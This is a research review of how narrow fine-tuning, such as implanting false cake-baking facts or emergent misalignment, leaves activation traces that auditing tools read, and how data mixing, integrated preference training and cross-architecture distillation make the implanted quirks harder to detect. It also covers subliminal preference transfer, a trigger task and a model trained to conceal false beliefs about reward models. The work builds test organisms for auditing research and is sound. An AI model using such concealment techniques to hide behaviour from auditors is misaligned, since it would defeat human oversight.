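In most language models, later tokens attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is, apparently as a default when no other token is more useful to attend to. Researchers call the first token an attention sink, and its activation vector is extremely long. This helped the team notice the trace, which first appeared in a principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. On unrelated text, a single direction dominated the activation differences, largely because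 the difference at the first token was huge.

None of this shows how much of the difference on a particular text is the constant part. One way to find out would be to subtract the average difference from the difference on each text and decode what remains. If baking words still appeared for text about company results, the model would be doing something more complicated than adding a constant.

### Constant vectors in other fine-tuned models

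Researchers studying out-of-context reasoning also found that fine-tuning can amount to adding a nearly constant vector. In this kind of reasoning, a model draws conclusions from its training data that no single example states. For instance, a model trained on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities may work out that the city is Tokyo and answer questions about it. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025; a different Wang from the one who described SDF) studied four such tasks in Gemma 3 12B. In the first three, the model had to identify cities from distances and directions, describe a numerical function after seeing only its inputs and outputs, and report whether it preferred risky or safe options after learning to choose one kind consistently. The fourth added a trigger that switched the model from safe choices to risky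 ones.

They found that a LoRA adapter on one well-chosen layer did at least as well as adapters on every layer, except on the trigger task, where everything generalised badly. A single adapter is easy to study because its whole contribution is the vector it adds to the layer's output at each token. The team recorded this vector at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example, then did the same for a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. This gave 40 vectors, or 780 pairs. Outside the trigger task, nearly all the pairs had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, so the vectors lay almost along a single line. The adapter had rank 64 and could have used 64 independent directions, but it used essentially one, even on the naval passage.

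The team also trained single vectors without an adapter. On the three tasks without a trigger, these did as well as the adapters or better. This only partly resembles the cake model's constant push, because the researchers added the vector only at the codename in the city and function tasks, and only at the last token before the answer in the risk task. The vector's length and sign can also change from token to token even when the similarity is close to 1 in absolute value.

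A vector of this kind may also be unreadable. The logit lens turned the vector for safe choices into words such as "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce", but it turned the Tokyo vector into fragments like "teger" and "arrer". When the team retrained the function vectors from different random starting points, the results were often quite dissimilar, though they had the same effect. So even if an auditor can't read a model's average difference, fine-tuning may still have added a constant vector.

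*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how the cat-loving model from the ADL study could fit the overfitting hypothesis, even though its number lists have no obvious connection to cats. The lists come from a teacher, a copy of the same model with an instruction such as "You love cats". This instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a nearly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same model can predict those numbers better by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also represents cats in that model. The lists therefore have the effect of this shift in common, although a reader wouldn't notice it.

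In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, the student's average shift became steadily more aligned with the teacher's during training. The alignment stayed around 0.1 for students that learned from a teacher without the instruction. Replacing the student's activation along the learned direction with the original model's, the same kind of swap the ADL study used, removed more than half of the trained preference. Blank and colleagues measured the shift on number prompts like those used in training, so the evidence that it also appears on unrelated text comes from the ADL study.

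They also looked at how training builds up such a vector. On data from a teacher with a shifted direction, the gradients (which the optimiser uses to update the model) have a component along that direction. It is tiny in any one batch but consistent across batches, so it can accumulate. This happens with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's updates separately. Plain gradient descent failed to install the vector because a few parameters with very large gradients outweighed the consistent component.

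The push can represent something narrower than a whole subject. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) fine-tuned small models on answers naming a favourite animal, and the models mainly learned a push towards the first fragment of the animal's name.

A constant vector also can't account for everything that fine-tuning teaches. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student on the teacher's writing about other things. On inputs like those the teacher had trained on, the student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in the outputs, and the best single vector the team found explained 39%. On inputs outside that range, the student explained 29% and the vector 11%. In a letter-counting task, accuracy was 27.3% for the original model, 48.8% with a single vector, and 59.8%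 for the best student.

The cake model presumably also learned more than a constant push, since it has to produce "450" when asked about oven temperature and "1/4 cup" when asked about vanilla. A training method might therefore weaken the push, and the trace it leaves, without weakening the belief.

### New facts that spill into unrelated answers

Training on a new fact can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming. They wrote 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to nonsense. Each ended on or near one of 12 keywords, all of them colours, places, jobs or foods. One text said that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". It also described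 sand and human skin as vermilion.

The researchers measured the spillover by giving the model openings such as "The color of sand typically is" and comparing the keyword's probability before and after training:

S = average over openings of [P_after(keyword | opening) / P_before(keyword | opening)]

A score of 100 could mean that the probability of "vermilion" rose from 0.01% to 1%. The team tested every text separately, in versions of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. The best predictor of spillover was how surprising the keyword was in its own text before training. Keywords tended to spill over if the model had given them a probability below about one in a thousand, with very little spillover above that level. Three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart, were enough to produce this pattern.

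This matters for implanted facts because the false ones are often surprising, and "450" is presumably an improbable oven temperature in a cake recipe. To test whether surprise causes the spillover, Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts with the most spillover so that they led up to the keyword gradually. For example, a text about vermilion bananas might mention a bright red-orange before using the word "vermilion". The median spillover fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. The team also tried discarding the largest 8% of the changes to the model's weights. In PaLM 2 this cut the median spillover by 96% and left memory of the text largely intact. Spillover and memory are therefore at least partly separable, as salience and firmness of belief are.

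The overfitting hypothesis doesn't explain spillover very well. Only one of the eight texts in each batch was new, and the other seven were ordinary instruction data or Wikipedia text. If the model had become more likely to say "vermilion" in every context, its loss on those seven would have risen. The spillover was also much weaker, though still present, when the opening was about a different theme, such as countries or jobs. So the model seems to have learned something closer to "colours are vermilion" than a general tendency to say "vermilion". In PaLM 2, spillover grew along with memory of the text during the first few training steps, but in Gemma and Llama it didn't, and the researchers say they still don't understand the mechanism.

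### What overfitting leaves unexplained

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also describes the underlying mechanism as unclear. One difficulty is that a little ordinary text weakens the trace considerably in real models. About one document in eleven is enough, yet in the invented example, a constant push would still remove more than 20 times as much loss as it added at that proportion. Perhaps the model learns from even a little ordinary text to tell the two kinds of document apart, and a conditional rule then works better than a constant push. This is a guess about how training proceeds, and the loss measurements don't test it.

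The evidence on LoRA also conflicts. Blank and colleagues found that students learned the teacher's vector less strongly and less consistently with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, and that the preference itself transferred only with LoRA. In the ADL study, full fine-tuning on synthetic documents left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA did. The signal in number lists is very faint, while the subject of a cake document is obvious. The two kinds of data may therefore behave differently, and results about one may not carry over to the other.

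The food model is perhaps the hardest to explain. A constant push towards food should have helped on all its training examples, yet the model had almost no trace. This may be because the picture reveals the subject before the model writes anything, so the push adds little. But the models trained on bad medical advice also saw a medical question before each answer, and they had a strong trace. The greater variety of the food examples may matter more. If so, a shared subject isn't enough to produce a strong trace, and we don't yet know how similar the training examples have to be.

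## Mixing in unrelated data, and what it costs

If the trace comes from training on documents that all share a subject, adding documents on other subjects should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B by mixing the synthetic documents with text from C4, a large public collection of web pages. Every mixture contained all 40,000 synthetic documents, and the most diluted added 80,000 web texts (a 1:2 ratio). The results are averages over three implanted facts (the cake tips, the Kansas referendum and the ALS drug), although one caption in the paper says five.

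If the researchers had fixed the total at 40,000 texts instead, a 1:1 mixture would have contained only 20,000 cake documents. A weaker trace might then have come from having fewer cake documents rather than from the web text. The drawback of their design is that the diluted models trained for longer, taking three times as many steps at 1:2.

### Measuring belief alongside the trace

A recipe that removes the trace is useful only if the model keeps the fact, so at each ratio the researchers recorded the False Fact Alignment (FFA) score alongside ADL's tokens and steered text. FFA is the mean of three tests: two-option multiple choice, an open-ended question, and a comparison of the true and false universe contexts. A language model judges the open-ended answers, and the researchers discard the ambiguous ones.

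Suppose a cake model favours the false version in 90% of the multiple-choice questions, 80% of the open-ended ones and 40% of the comparisons. Its FFA is 0.7. A model that scores 70% on all three tests has the same FFA but does much better on the comparisons, the most demanding test. Discarding ambiguous answers can also inflate the score of a model that often gives them. If 40 of 100 open-ended answers are false, 10 are true and 50 are ambiguous, the score for that test is 80%. A model that guessed would choose the false version in about half of the two-option questions, so an FFA score means little without the reference model's score.

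### Results in the three models

Even the smallest addition, 4,000 web texts (a ratio of 1:0.1), greatly reduced the trace. With more web text, the trace kept shrinking in Gemma. Qwen behaved similarly, but some relevant tokens remained at every ratio. By 1:2, the steered answers of all three models were about as similar to the synthetic documents as ordinary answers are. FFA fell somewhat in Qwen and Gemma, but much less than the trace did.

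In Llama, the trace dropped to the level of the baselines at 1:0.1, but FFA also fell noticeably, so the model may hardly hold the implanted fact. This looks like the best of the three results by ADL alone, but a benchmark built on this model could penalize a method for correctly reporting nothing.

The investigating agents did badly on mixed models. At 1:1, no agent averaged above grade 2 in any setting. A 2 means the agent found the rough topic, so an average just below 2 could still include many runs that found it. An earlier trial by the same researchers, with 16,000 documents about the Kansas referendum, showed a more complete drop. The agent with ADL output and five questions scored 3 on the purely narrow model and 1, the lowest grade, at 1:1.

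### The token budget

The web texts' length affects the cost as much as their number. If they are also about 500 tokens long, the budget looks like this:

| Mixing ratio | Web texts added | Total tokens | Training cost | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 0 | 20 million | 1× | 100% |
| 1:0.1 | 4,000 | 22 million | 1.1× | 91% |
| 1:0.5 | 20,000 | 30 million | 1.5× | 67% |
| 1:1 | 40,000 | 40 million | 2× | 50% |
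| 1:2 | 80,000 | 60 million | 3× | 33% |

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. On a GPU that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the plain run would take about 9 minutes for a model with 1.7 billion weights, and the 1:2 run about 26 minutes. With 70 billion weights, they would take roughly 6 and 17.5 hours. LoRA needs somewhat less compute. The web text is free, but a language model has to write and revise every synthetic document.

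So compute is rarely a reason to stop at 1:1 or 1:2. It becomes a constraint only if the builder wants the implanted subject to be about as rare as subjects are in pretraining. Reducing the cake documents to 0.1% of the training text would take a ratio of 1:999, or 20 billion tokens.

### Fewer documents, and blocking the push

Training on fewer synthetic documents, without mixing in unrelated data, also weakens the trace and takes less compute. Minder and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 1.7B with the cake tips and the Kansas referendum. The trace shrank considerably, but so did FFA. Training on fewer documents only stops the same process earlier, when the model has acquired less of both the push and the fact. Web text works against the push but contains little about oven temperatures, so it should interfere less with the fact.

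Concept ablation, which removes the relevant directions from the model's activations during training, reduced the trace only modestly. It also requires training two models, an ordinary one to find which directions to remove and then another with those directions removed. Two runs on 20 million tokens use as much compute as one run with unrelated data mixed in at 1:1, which reduced the trace more.

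Mixing worked less well on the models with emergent misalignment. The researchers added unrelated conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of chat data, because the bad advice is also in chat form. This weakened the trace, but an agent with ADL output still earned higher grades than the best chat-only agent with 50 questions. Chat data can also have side effects of its own, so the builder needs to check the model for them.

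The misalignment mostly survived mixing, as measured by how many of the reasonably coherent answers scored below 30 for alignment. The subject of the advice made far more difference than mixing did: financial advice produced the most misaligned answers and medical advice the fewest, with or without the added conversations. The mixed models were also about as coherent as the others, so incoherence doesn't explain the remaining bad answers. Emergent misalignment evidently doesn't depend on training only on bad advice. This result is only partly good for a benchmark builder, because the trace survives dilution along with the behaviour.

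### When dilution stops a model from learning a fact

Adding more unrelated text might eventually prevent the model from learning the fact at all. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that this can happen abruptly. They mixed educational web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer in varied wording. They trained models on the mixture, mostly from scratch, and checked whether the models could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

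A model with 70 million weights, trained on a mixture containing 320,000 biographies, learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less. Accuracy began to climb steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. For a model with 410 million weights and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text and reached 80% when they made up 40%.

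More training barely helped at a share of 20%. The smaller model's accuracy was still near zero after it had trained 16 times as long and seen each biography about 3,000 times. Above a share of 40%, halving the share roughly doubled the number of steps the model needed to reach a given accuracy, as one would expect. Below 40%, the number of steps grew exponentially or faster as the share fell.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model can store only so much, and training spends that capacity wherever it lowers the loss most. Let r be the share of biographies in the text, M the model's capacity and m the part of it spent on biographies. In simplified form, training minimises

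L(m) = r · L_bio(m) + (1 − r) · L_web(M − m)

Each unit of capacity spent on biographies lowers L_bio by about the same amount, c, because every biography is equally common and equally hard to store. Let g be the amount by which one more unit lowers the loss on web text. Storing biographies pays only if

r · c > (1 − r) · g

For example, if c = 1 and g = 0.4, the threshold is a biography share of about 29%. Below that, the model does best by using every unit of capacity for web text, so it stores no biographies. Training for longer doesn't help, because repeating the biographies changes neither side of the inequality. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so its g is smaller and its threshold is lower. Gu and colleagues found that the threshold falls as a power of model size.

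An implanted fact gets a much larger share of the training text than a fact from the biographies does. The 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million facts, so at a share of 20% each fact gets one part in eight million of the training text. The cake documents teach seven key facts, so even at 1:2 each gets about one part in 21. The model has also finished pretraining and has little left to gain from more web text. So a capacity limit can't plausibly explain why Llama lost much of its belief at 1:0.1, when synthetic documents still made up 91% of the data. Perhaps some of Llama's apparent belief was the push itself, which could favour "450" in a multiple-choice question even if the model had no settled view about ovens. Looking at the three FFA tests separately would give a hint, because a belief of that kind should do worst on the context comparison.

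The threshold could matter for a builder who implants many facts in one model or dilutes far beyond 1:2. If the model doesn't learn a fact, the sensible response is to make each fact more frequent, since more training on the same mixture may do nothing. Gu and colleagues did this in two ways, by dropping a random part of the biographies and by adding shorter rewordings, and both increased the number of biographies the models remembered. They also found similar thresholds for a skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points, so trained behaviours may be affected as well as facts.

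Their results are also a reason not to choose a ratio on a small model and apply it to a large one, since a mixture that teaches a small model nothing may work well on a larger one. Slocum and colleagues, working mostly with a 70B model, found that belief in the implanted facts stayed largely intact at a 1:1 ratio. This fits the pattern, though their training recipe also differed in other ways.

### Removing the trace or hiding it from ADL

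Part of the weakening is real, since undoing the average difference did only about half as much harm at 1:2 as in unmixed models. But about half the effect remains, and ADL's readouts can miss it for two reasons.

One is sample size. In the earlier illustration, a push of 0.1 units was ten standard errors from zero after 10,000 texts. If mixing shrank the push to 0.01, it would be only one standard error from zero and look like noise. An auditor who used a million texts would again find it ten standard errors from zero.

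More text doesn't help with the other reason, that the web text leaves a trace too. Kocher and colleagues noticed this when they applied Diff Mining, their method of counting the tokens whose output scores rise most, to mixed models. As the share of web text grew, cake words became less prominent and pornographic words often became more prominent. The researchers suggest that the web text contains such language and that chat training had previously suppressed it. Because the list includes only the 20 strongest tokens, the new words can displace cake words even if the scores of cake words rise as much as before.

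Diff Mining beat ADL on both relevant tokens and agent grades at every ratio from 1:0 to 1:2, though Kocher and colleagues tested this only on Qwen3 1.7B with the cake tips. At least for this model and this fact, ADL's weak results at 1:1 and 1:2 understate how much an auditor can detect. The comparison somewhat favors Diff Mining, because the researchers used ADL with the logit lens instead of the stronger Patchscope.

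The method doesn't need much text. On a 1:0.5 model, the researchers varied its settings one at a time and got strong results with a few hundred texts, about ten token positions in each, and lists of at least 100 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, any given token would appear by chance on about 0.08% of 100-token lists, so a consistent rise is noticeable after relatively few texts.

A trace can rise far above chance, as it did in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that another team had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to conceal those beliefs. (Reward models score a model's answers during training.) One of the beliefs was that reward models penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin, and "Kotlin" appeared on 14.9% of the lists, nearly 200 times the chance rate. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

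Some of the other beliefs showed up only when the researchers fed the models different text. Multilingual text brought out words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and school maths problems brought out "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. If mixing teaches a model to bring up baking only in texts where it is likely to appear, the trace may likewise remain only on such texts, so finding no trace on general web text wouldn't show that it is gone.

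There is also reason to expect some trace at the very start of a text, where the model has no context to indicate whether the text is one of the synthetic documents. In a 1:1 mixture, half of the training texts were synthetic, so a well-fitted model should initially give baking a probability of about one half, then lower it once the opening words point to another subject. At 1:2 the initial probability would still be a third. This could account for the relevant tokens that never disappeared in Qwen, but it doesn't fit Llama, where the initial probability at 1:0.1 should have been ten in eleven. The fixed tag that Slocum and colleagues put at the start of each synthetic document would avoid the problem, because its absence marks a text as ordinary.

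### What a dictionary of features recovers

A crosscoder, a more elaborate method, can pick out changes that are rare or depend on the text. It learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, and approximates both models' activations on any text by adding a few of them together. Each latent has one vector for the reference model and one for the fine-tuned model. The models share a latent if its two vectors are about equally long, but if the fine-tuned model's vector is much longer, fine-tuning probably created or strengthened that latent.

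Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow fine-tuning because its effects are small and a dictionary can reconstruct most activations well without them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) changes the training in three ways. It adds a penalty for failing to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for latents that the models need not share, and allows only those latents to account for the difference. It also has each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then runs both models on all the answers, so that differences between the models' answers appear in the data.

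The researchers tested this on ten narrowly trained models: two with implanted facts, six with emergent misalignment, one Taboo model and one trained to express a love of cats. They counted a success if a latent's typical texts matched the training and adding or subtracting the latent changed the model's behaviour accordingly. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and plain crosscoders succeeded on four, though the paper lists five successes for one plain version.

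In the cake model, the strongest crosscoder latent was active on words such as "cake", "butter" and "450". The reference model normally denies that professional bakers recommend 450°F, but adding this latent made it agree that they do. A crosscoder latent can apparently represent the false claim as well as the subject, whereas adding the average difference made the reference model write about cakes without the false facts.

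By default, the researchers included the fine-tuning documents in Delta-Crosscoder's training data, but an auditor wouldn't have those documents. They got similar results without them for emergent misalignment and the Kansas referendum, but didn't repeat the work for the cake model. Training the crosscoder used about 200 million tokens, 4,000 times as many as ADL needs. When a language model graded how well the outputs revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as ADL on implanted facts and worse on the cat model.

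Kassem and colleagues also checked for false alarms by comparing Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy, and no latent stood out. This is an easy test because identical models have no differences to find. A comparison with a model trained further on ordinary web text would be more convincing and more relevant to mixing. All ten successes come from narrowly trained models, so it is unclear how much Delta-Crosscoder would recover at mixing ratios of 1:1 or 1:2. But it looks for changes that appear only on some texts, and mixing would leave such changes if it taught the model to activate baking-related representations only in certain contexts.

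### Choosing a ratio

Minder and colleagues advise builders to mix in as much unrelated data as they can while the model keeps the implanted fact. That is reasonable as a starting point, though later comparisons at equal strength of behaviour found that mixing doesn't reliably make a model harder to read. The right ratio also depends on the model, as Llama's result makes plain, so a builder has to find it by measurement:

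1. Before training, give the reference model the three FFA tests and record each result separately. Run the investigating agent without ADL output as well, to see how much it can learn from conversation alone.
2. Train the model that the benchmark will use, and not a smaller stand-in, at several ratios with the same synthetic documents. The five ratios in the table come to 172 million tokens, or about 50 GPU hours for a 70B model under the earlier assumptions.
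3. Repeat the FFA tests on each version and note how many open-ended answers the judge discarded. Rule out any ratio at which the context comparison falls well below its level in the unmixed model, even if the average still looks healthy.
4. Among the ratios that remain, measure the trace with ADL and with Diff Mining, on general web text and on text close to the implanted subject. Record the length of the average difference too.
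5. Train one control model on web text alone, for as many steps as the mixed model. Comparing the mixed model with this control removes much of the trace that the web text leaves, and shows whether it was covering up the implanted fact.

An auditor won't have the control model, so a trace that appears only in a comparison with that model threatens the benchmark less than one that Diff Mining finds against the original model. If mixing in web text removes the belief before it removes the trace, adding more won't help. The builder can try the fixed tag or a larger model, and if neither works, should leave that fact out of the benchmark.

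## Comparing training recipes at equal strength of behaviour

When researchers diluted the cake documents with web text, the trace weakened, but so did the models' belief in the false facts. Some of the drop in readability may therefore have come from the models learning less. Almost any recipe will produce a model that is hard to read if training stops early enough, so a fair comparison requires models that show the trained behaviour equally often.

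Suppose one recipe produces a model that recommends 450°F in 90% of its answers about cakes, and another produces a model that does so in 30%. If a white-box method finds the fact only in the 90% model, the first recipe might leave a clearer trace, or the model might just have learned the fact better. To find out, researchers would have to train the 30% model for longer, or the 90% model for less time, until the two rates match.

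Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 models using seven recipes, and another 96 by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers.

### Three quirks and seven recipes

The team gave each model one of three harmless quirks. CakeBake models give the false baking tips described earlier, ItalianFood models favour Italian dishes when discussing food, and MilitarySubmarine models bring up submarines when discussing military matters. The team used two base models with about a billion weights each, Gemma 3 1B and OLMo 2 1B. OLMo 2 1B is an open model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate checkpoints.

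The recipes come in four kinds:

- Integrated DPO puts response pairs that show the quirk into the model's general preference-training data, so there is no separate implanting step.
- Post-hoc DPO takes a finished model and trains it on pairs in which the preferred response shows the quirk.
- Transcript training is supervised fine-tuning on the prompts and preferred responses from those same pairs.
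- SDF uses documents that express the quirk indirectly.

Each of the three post-hoc kinds has an unmixed version and a version diluted 1:1 with unrelated data, which accounts for six of the seven recipes. SDF was diluted with C4 web text, and the other two with HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. All runs updated every model weight rather than using LoRA.

Training each of three quirks with seven recipes on two base models gives 42 models. Retraining the seven OLMo cake models with the data in two other orders adds 14, and five submarine models trained on data from a different source bring the total to 61.

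### Matching the quirk expression rate

The quirk expression rate (QER) is the share of responses to relevant prompts in which a model shows its quirk. To measure it, the team collected one response to each of 435 prompts per quirk and had Gemini 3 Flash judge the responses. Within each model family, the team adjusted the learning rate and number of training steps for every other recipe until its QER roughly matched the integrated model's.

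The resulting rates were roughly 30% for CakeBake, 12% for ItalianFood and 75% for MilitarySubmarine. Untrained models already scored about 3% on the first two quirks, and 21% (OLMo) or 15% (Gemma) on submarines, which come up naturally in answers about war.

The match is approximate. On OLMo, the ItalianFood rates run from 9.2% to 14.5%. After subtracting the untrained model's 3%, the highest rate is almost twice the lowest. The team trained each quirk at only one level, so we can't tell how much a gap of this size affects readability.

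QER also measures only how often a model shows a behaviour. Models trained with different recipes might have the same QER but hold the belief more or less firmly, and the study doesn't measure this. In a post about the first version of *The Model Organism Lottery*, the team suspected that its recipes still produced behavioural differences that QER doesn't capture.

The team also ran two checks for quirks that leak into unrelated conversation. On 1,000 general chat prompts, the directly trained models in the main results showed their quirk at most 1% of the time. In the second check, the team gave a language model ordinary answers to 20 unrelated prompts and asked it to guess the quirk of the model that wrote them. It could guess the quirk of the OLMo submarine models trained with SDF, and the team left all the submarine SDF models out of the main results.

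The recipes needed very different amounts of training to reach the same QER. On OLMo, the integrated cake model was trained on all 378,301 pairs of the preference dataset, while unmixed post-hoc DPO needed 2,688 pairs and unmixed SDF needed 960 documents.

### Activation oracles and the Jacobian lens

The team read these models with the logit lens and with steering, much as in the ADL study, and with two newer methods.

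An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe, in ordinary sentences, activations that researchers insert into it. The team used oracles as follows:

1. They ran 20 prompts unrelated to any quirk through the trained model and its reference model, and recorded the activation differences at two layers.
2. They inserted these differences into the oracle one token at a time, in segments and as whole sequences, and asked it in general terms what information they contained. This gave 50 descriptions for each prompt.
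3. An investigator, again Gemini 3 Flash, read the descriptions from five prompts at a time and named the quirk it thought the training had introduced. It had no information about the possible answers.
4. One judge checked whether the investigator had found the right topic, and another checked the details. The score is the average of the two pass rates at whichever layer gave the better result.

If the investigator found the topic in 60% of its attempts and the details in 20%, the model would score 40%. A middling score can mean that the topic is easy to find but the details are not. The team estimated how often the judges pass a wrong answer by applying the judge for one quirk to models with a different quirk. At the earlier layer, the upper bound on this rate was between 2.7% and 6.4%, nearly all of it due to one prompt about intelligent machines in a dystopian future. At the later layer,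 it was zero.

The Jacobian lens, which comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), addresses the logit lens's weakness in middle layers, where a subject may lie along a different direction from the one the last layer uses. It first estimates what the layers in between would do to the activation:

p = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · δ(ℓ, j))), where J(ℓ) is the average of ∂h_final / ∂h(ℓ)

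Each entry of the matrix J(ℓ) measures how much a slight change in one number of layer ℓ's activation changes one number of the final layer's activation, averaged over many texts and positions. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations, and baking lies along (1, 0) in the middle layer and (0, 1) in the last. The logit lens would decode (1, 0) as whatever that direction means in the last layer, which might be tennis. Multiplying by J(ℓ) turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the Jacobian lens decodes it as baking.

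For both lenses, the team had a judge mark the relevant words among the 100 most probable tokens, added up their probabilities, and averaged the sums over 35 positions around the start of a chat response. A score of 50% means that, on average, half of the probability went to words related to the quirk. The team again set the noise floor by applying each judge to models with other quirks. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into labelled features, but left those results out of the main ones because only one of twelve models rose above the noise floor.

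### Large differences at the same QER

Readability varied widely within each family. The OLMo submarine models show this most clearly, because their QERs are close together and the logit lens gives strong readings on them. The readings here come from the last layer:

| Recipe | Training examples seen | QER | Probability on submarine-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 385,283 | 80.5% | 3.4% |
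| Post-hoc DPO, mixed | 640 | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Post-hoc DPO, unmixed | 368 | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 3,040 | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 1,040 | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The unmixed transcript model scores 20 times as high as the integrated model, though it mentions submarines slightly less often. The strength of a behaviour is evidently a poor predictor of how easy it is to read from the model's activations.

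The ranking of the recipes varied between quirks. In the OLMo cake family, the two SDF models scored 2.1% and 2.4% on the logit lens, by far the highest, while the transcript models scored close to zero. Other differences between the models may contribute to this, since *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reanalysed 19 of the models and found that the logit lens does better on those with less damage to their general abilities.

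The random order of the training data seems to matter much less. The three versions of each cake model, trained on the same data in different orders, mostly had similar scores. This is only moderately reassuring, because the cake models are all hard to read, so their scores have little room to vary. The other two quirks have only one model per recipe.

### Integrated training

The most consistent result concerns integrated DPO. Under activation oracles and steering, the integrated model was the least or second least readable in essentially every family, on both base models. To make one, the team followed these steps:

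1. Start from the OLMo checkpoint that has been through supervised fine-tuning but not yet preference training, and take the public dataset that OLMo's developers used for the next stage.
2. Find the pairs about the relevant subject. A language model labels several thousand pairs, a simple classifier learns from the labels, and the classifier then searches the whole dataset.
3. Add the quirk. For ItalianFood, a language model rewrote preferred responses that were already in the dataset. There was too little military material, so the team took suitable pairs from other preference datasets and rewrote those. For CakeBake, it generated new pairs whose two responses differ in a single false fact.
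4. Run the whole preference-training stage on the modified dataset.

Examples of the quirk make up less than 2.5% of the data. For CakeBake, that is about one pair in 40, and the rest are ordinary preference pairs.

Gemma's developers have not published its post-training data, so the team gave the finished Gemma model an extra round of preference training on OLMo's dataset and added the quirk in that round. This is less realistic because the original model never went through that stage.

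Integrated training differs from mixed post-hoc DPO in at least three ways: it uses far more unrelated data, it spreads the quirk across an entire training stage instead of teaching it at the end, and it usually uses a lower learning rate. Any of these could make the quirk harder to read, and the study doesn't vary them one at a time.

The logit lens gives one apparent exception, but it is weak evidence. The integrated ItalianFood model on OLMo has the highest score in its family, 2.4%, at the middle layer, where no ItalianFood score rises above the noise floor, according to one of the paper's appendices. At the two later layers the team examined, the integrated model scores far below the mixed DPO model.

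An integrated run takes about four hours on four H100 GPUs, while a post-hoc run takes half an hour on a single A100. An integrated run also requires the developer's post-training data, which is rarely public.

### Distillation into a different model

Distillation gave similarly low readability at much lower cost. The team always used a student with a different architecture from its teacher's, so OLMo models learned from Gemma models and the reverse:

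1. A teacher that already has the quirk answers the prompts from the quirk's post-hoc training data. The team keeps all the answers, whether or not they show the quirk.
2. A clean copy of the other base model trains on the prompts and the teacher's answers. In the mixed version, it also trains on an equal number of the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts.
3. Training stops when the student's QER is within one standard error of the teacher's, provided that the student shows the quirk on fewer than 1.5% of unrelated prompts.
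4. The team compares the student with the reference model for its own architecture.

Under activation oracles, students of trained teachers averaged 16.3%, against 41.1% for directly trained models. The average was lower for every quirk on both architectures, by between 5.3 and 55 percentage points. The teacher's own training made a large difference:

| Model | Average activation oracle score |
|---|---|
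| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of SDF teachers | 21.7% |
| Integrated DPO models | 10.8% |
| Students of post-hoc DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

A builder without a developer's data can therefore train a teacher with post-hoc DPO and distil it into another model. The resulting model is about as hard to read as an integrated one.

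Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to read partly because their training data has an unnatural style. A student is trained only on its teacher's answers, in which the quirk appears amid the teacher's ordinary writing. This explanation is plausible, but one set of results counts against it. The team also distilled from teachers that had no special training and showed the quirk only because their prompt told them to. These teachers' answers should look natural too, yet their students were among the easiest to read. The comparison is imperfect, because these students showed their quirk on up to 3.2% of unrelated prompts and some revealed it in ordinary answers.

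A distilled model isn't realistic just because its score is low. The student still learns its quirk in a short, narrow run at the end of training, which is not how an ordinary model acquires its knowledge. Distilled models are useful as difficult test cases, but integrated models are closer to real post-training.

### Data source, architecture and reference model

The wording of the training data affects how easily a quirk can be read from a model, even when the quirk and the recipe stay the same. The original submarine data was existing preference pairs with submarines written into the preferred responses. When the team had a language model write entire pairs instead, the quirk was generally harder to read from the resulting models. The team didn't identify which features of the data caused the difference.

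The ranking of the recipes sometimes changed with the base model, so a recipe that hides a quirk well in one model may not do so in another. Under activation oracles and steering, the rankings for ItalianFood were similar in OLMo and Gemma, but those for CakeBake differed substantially.

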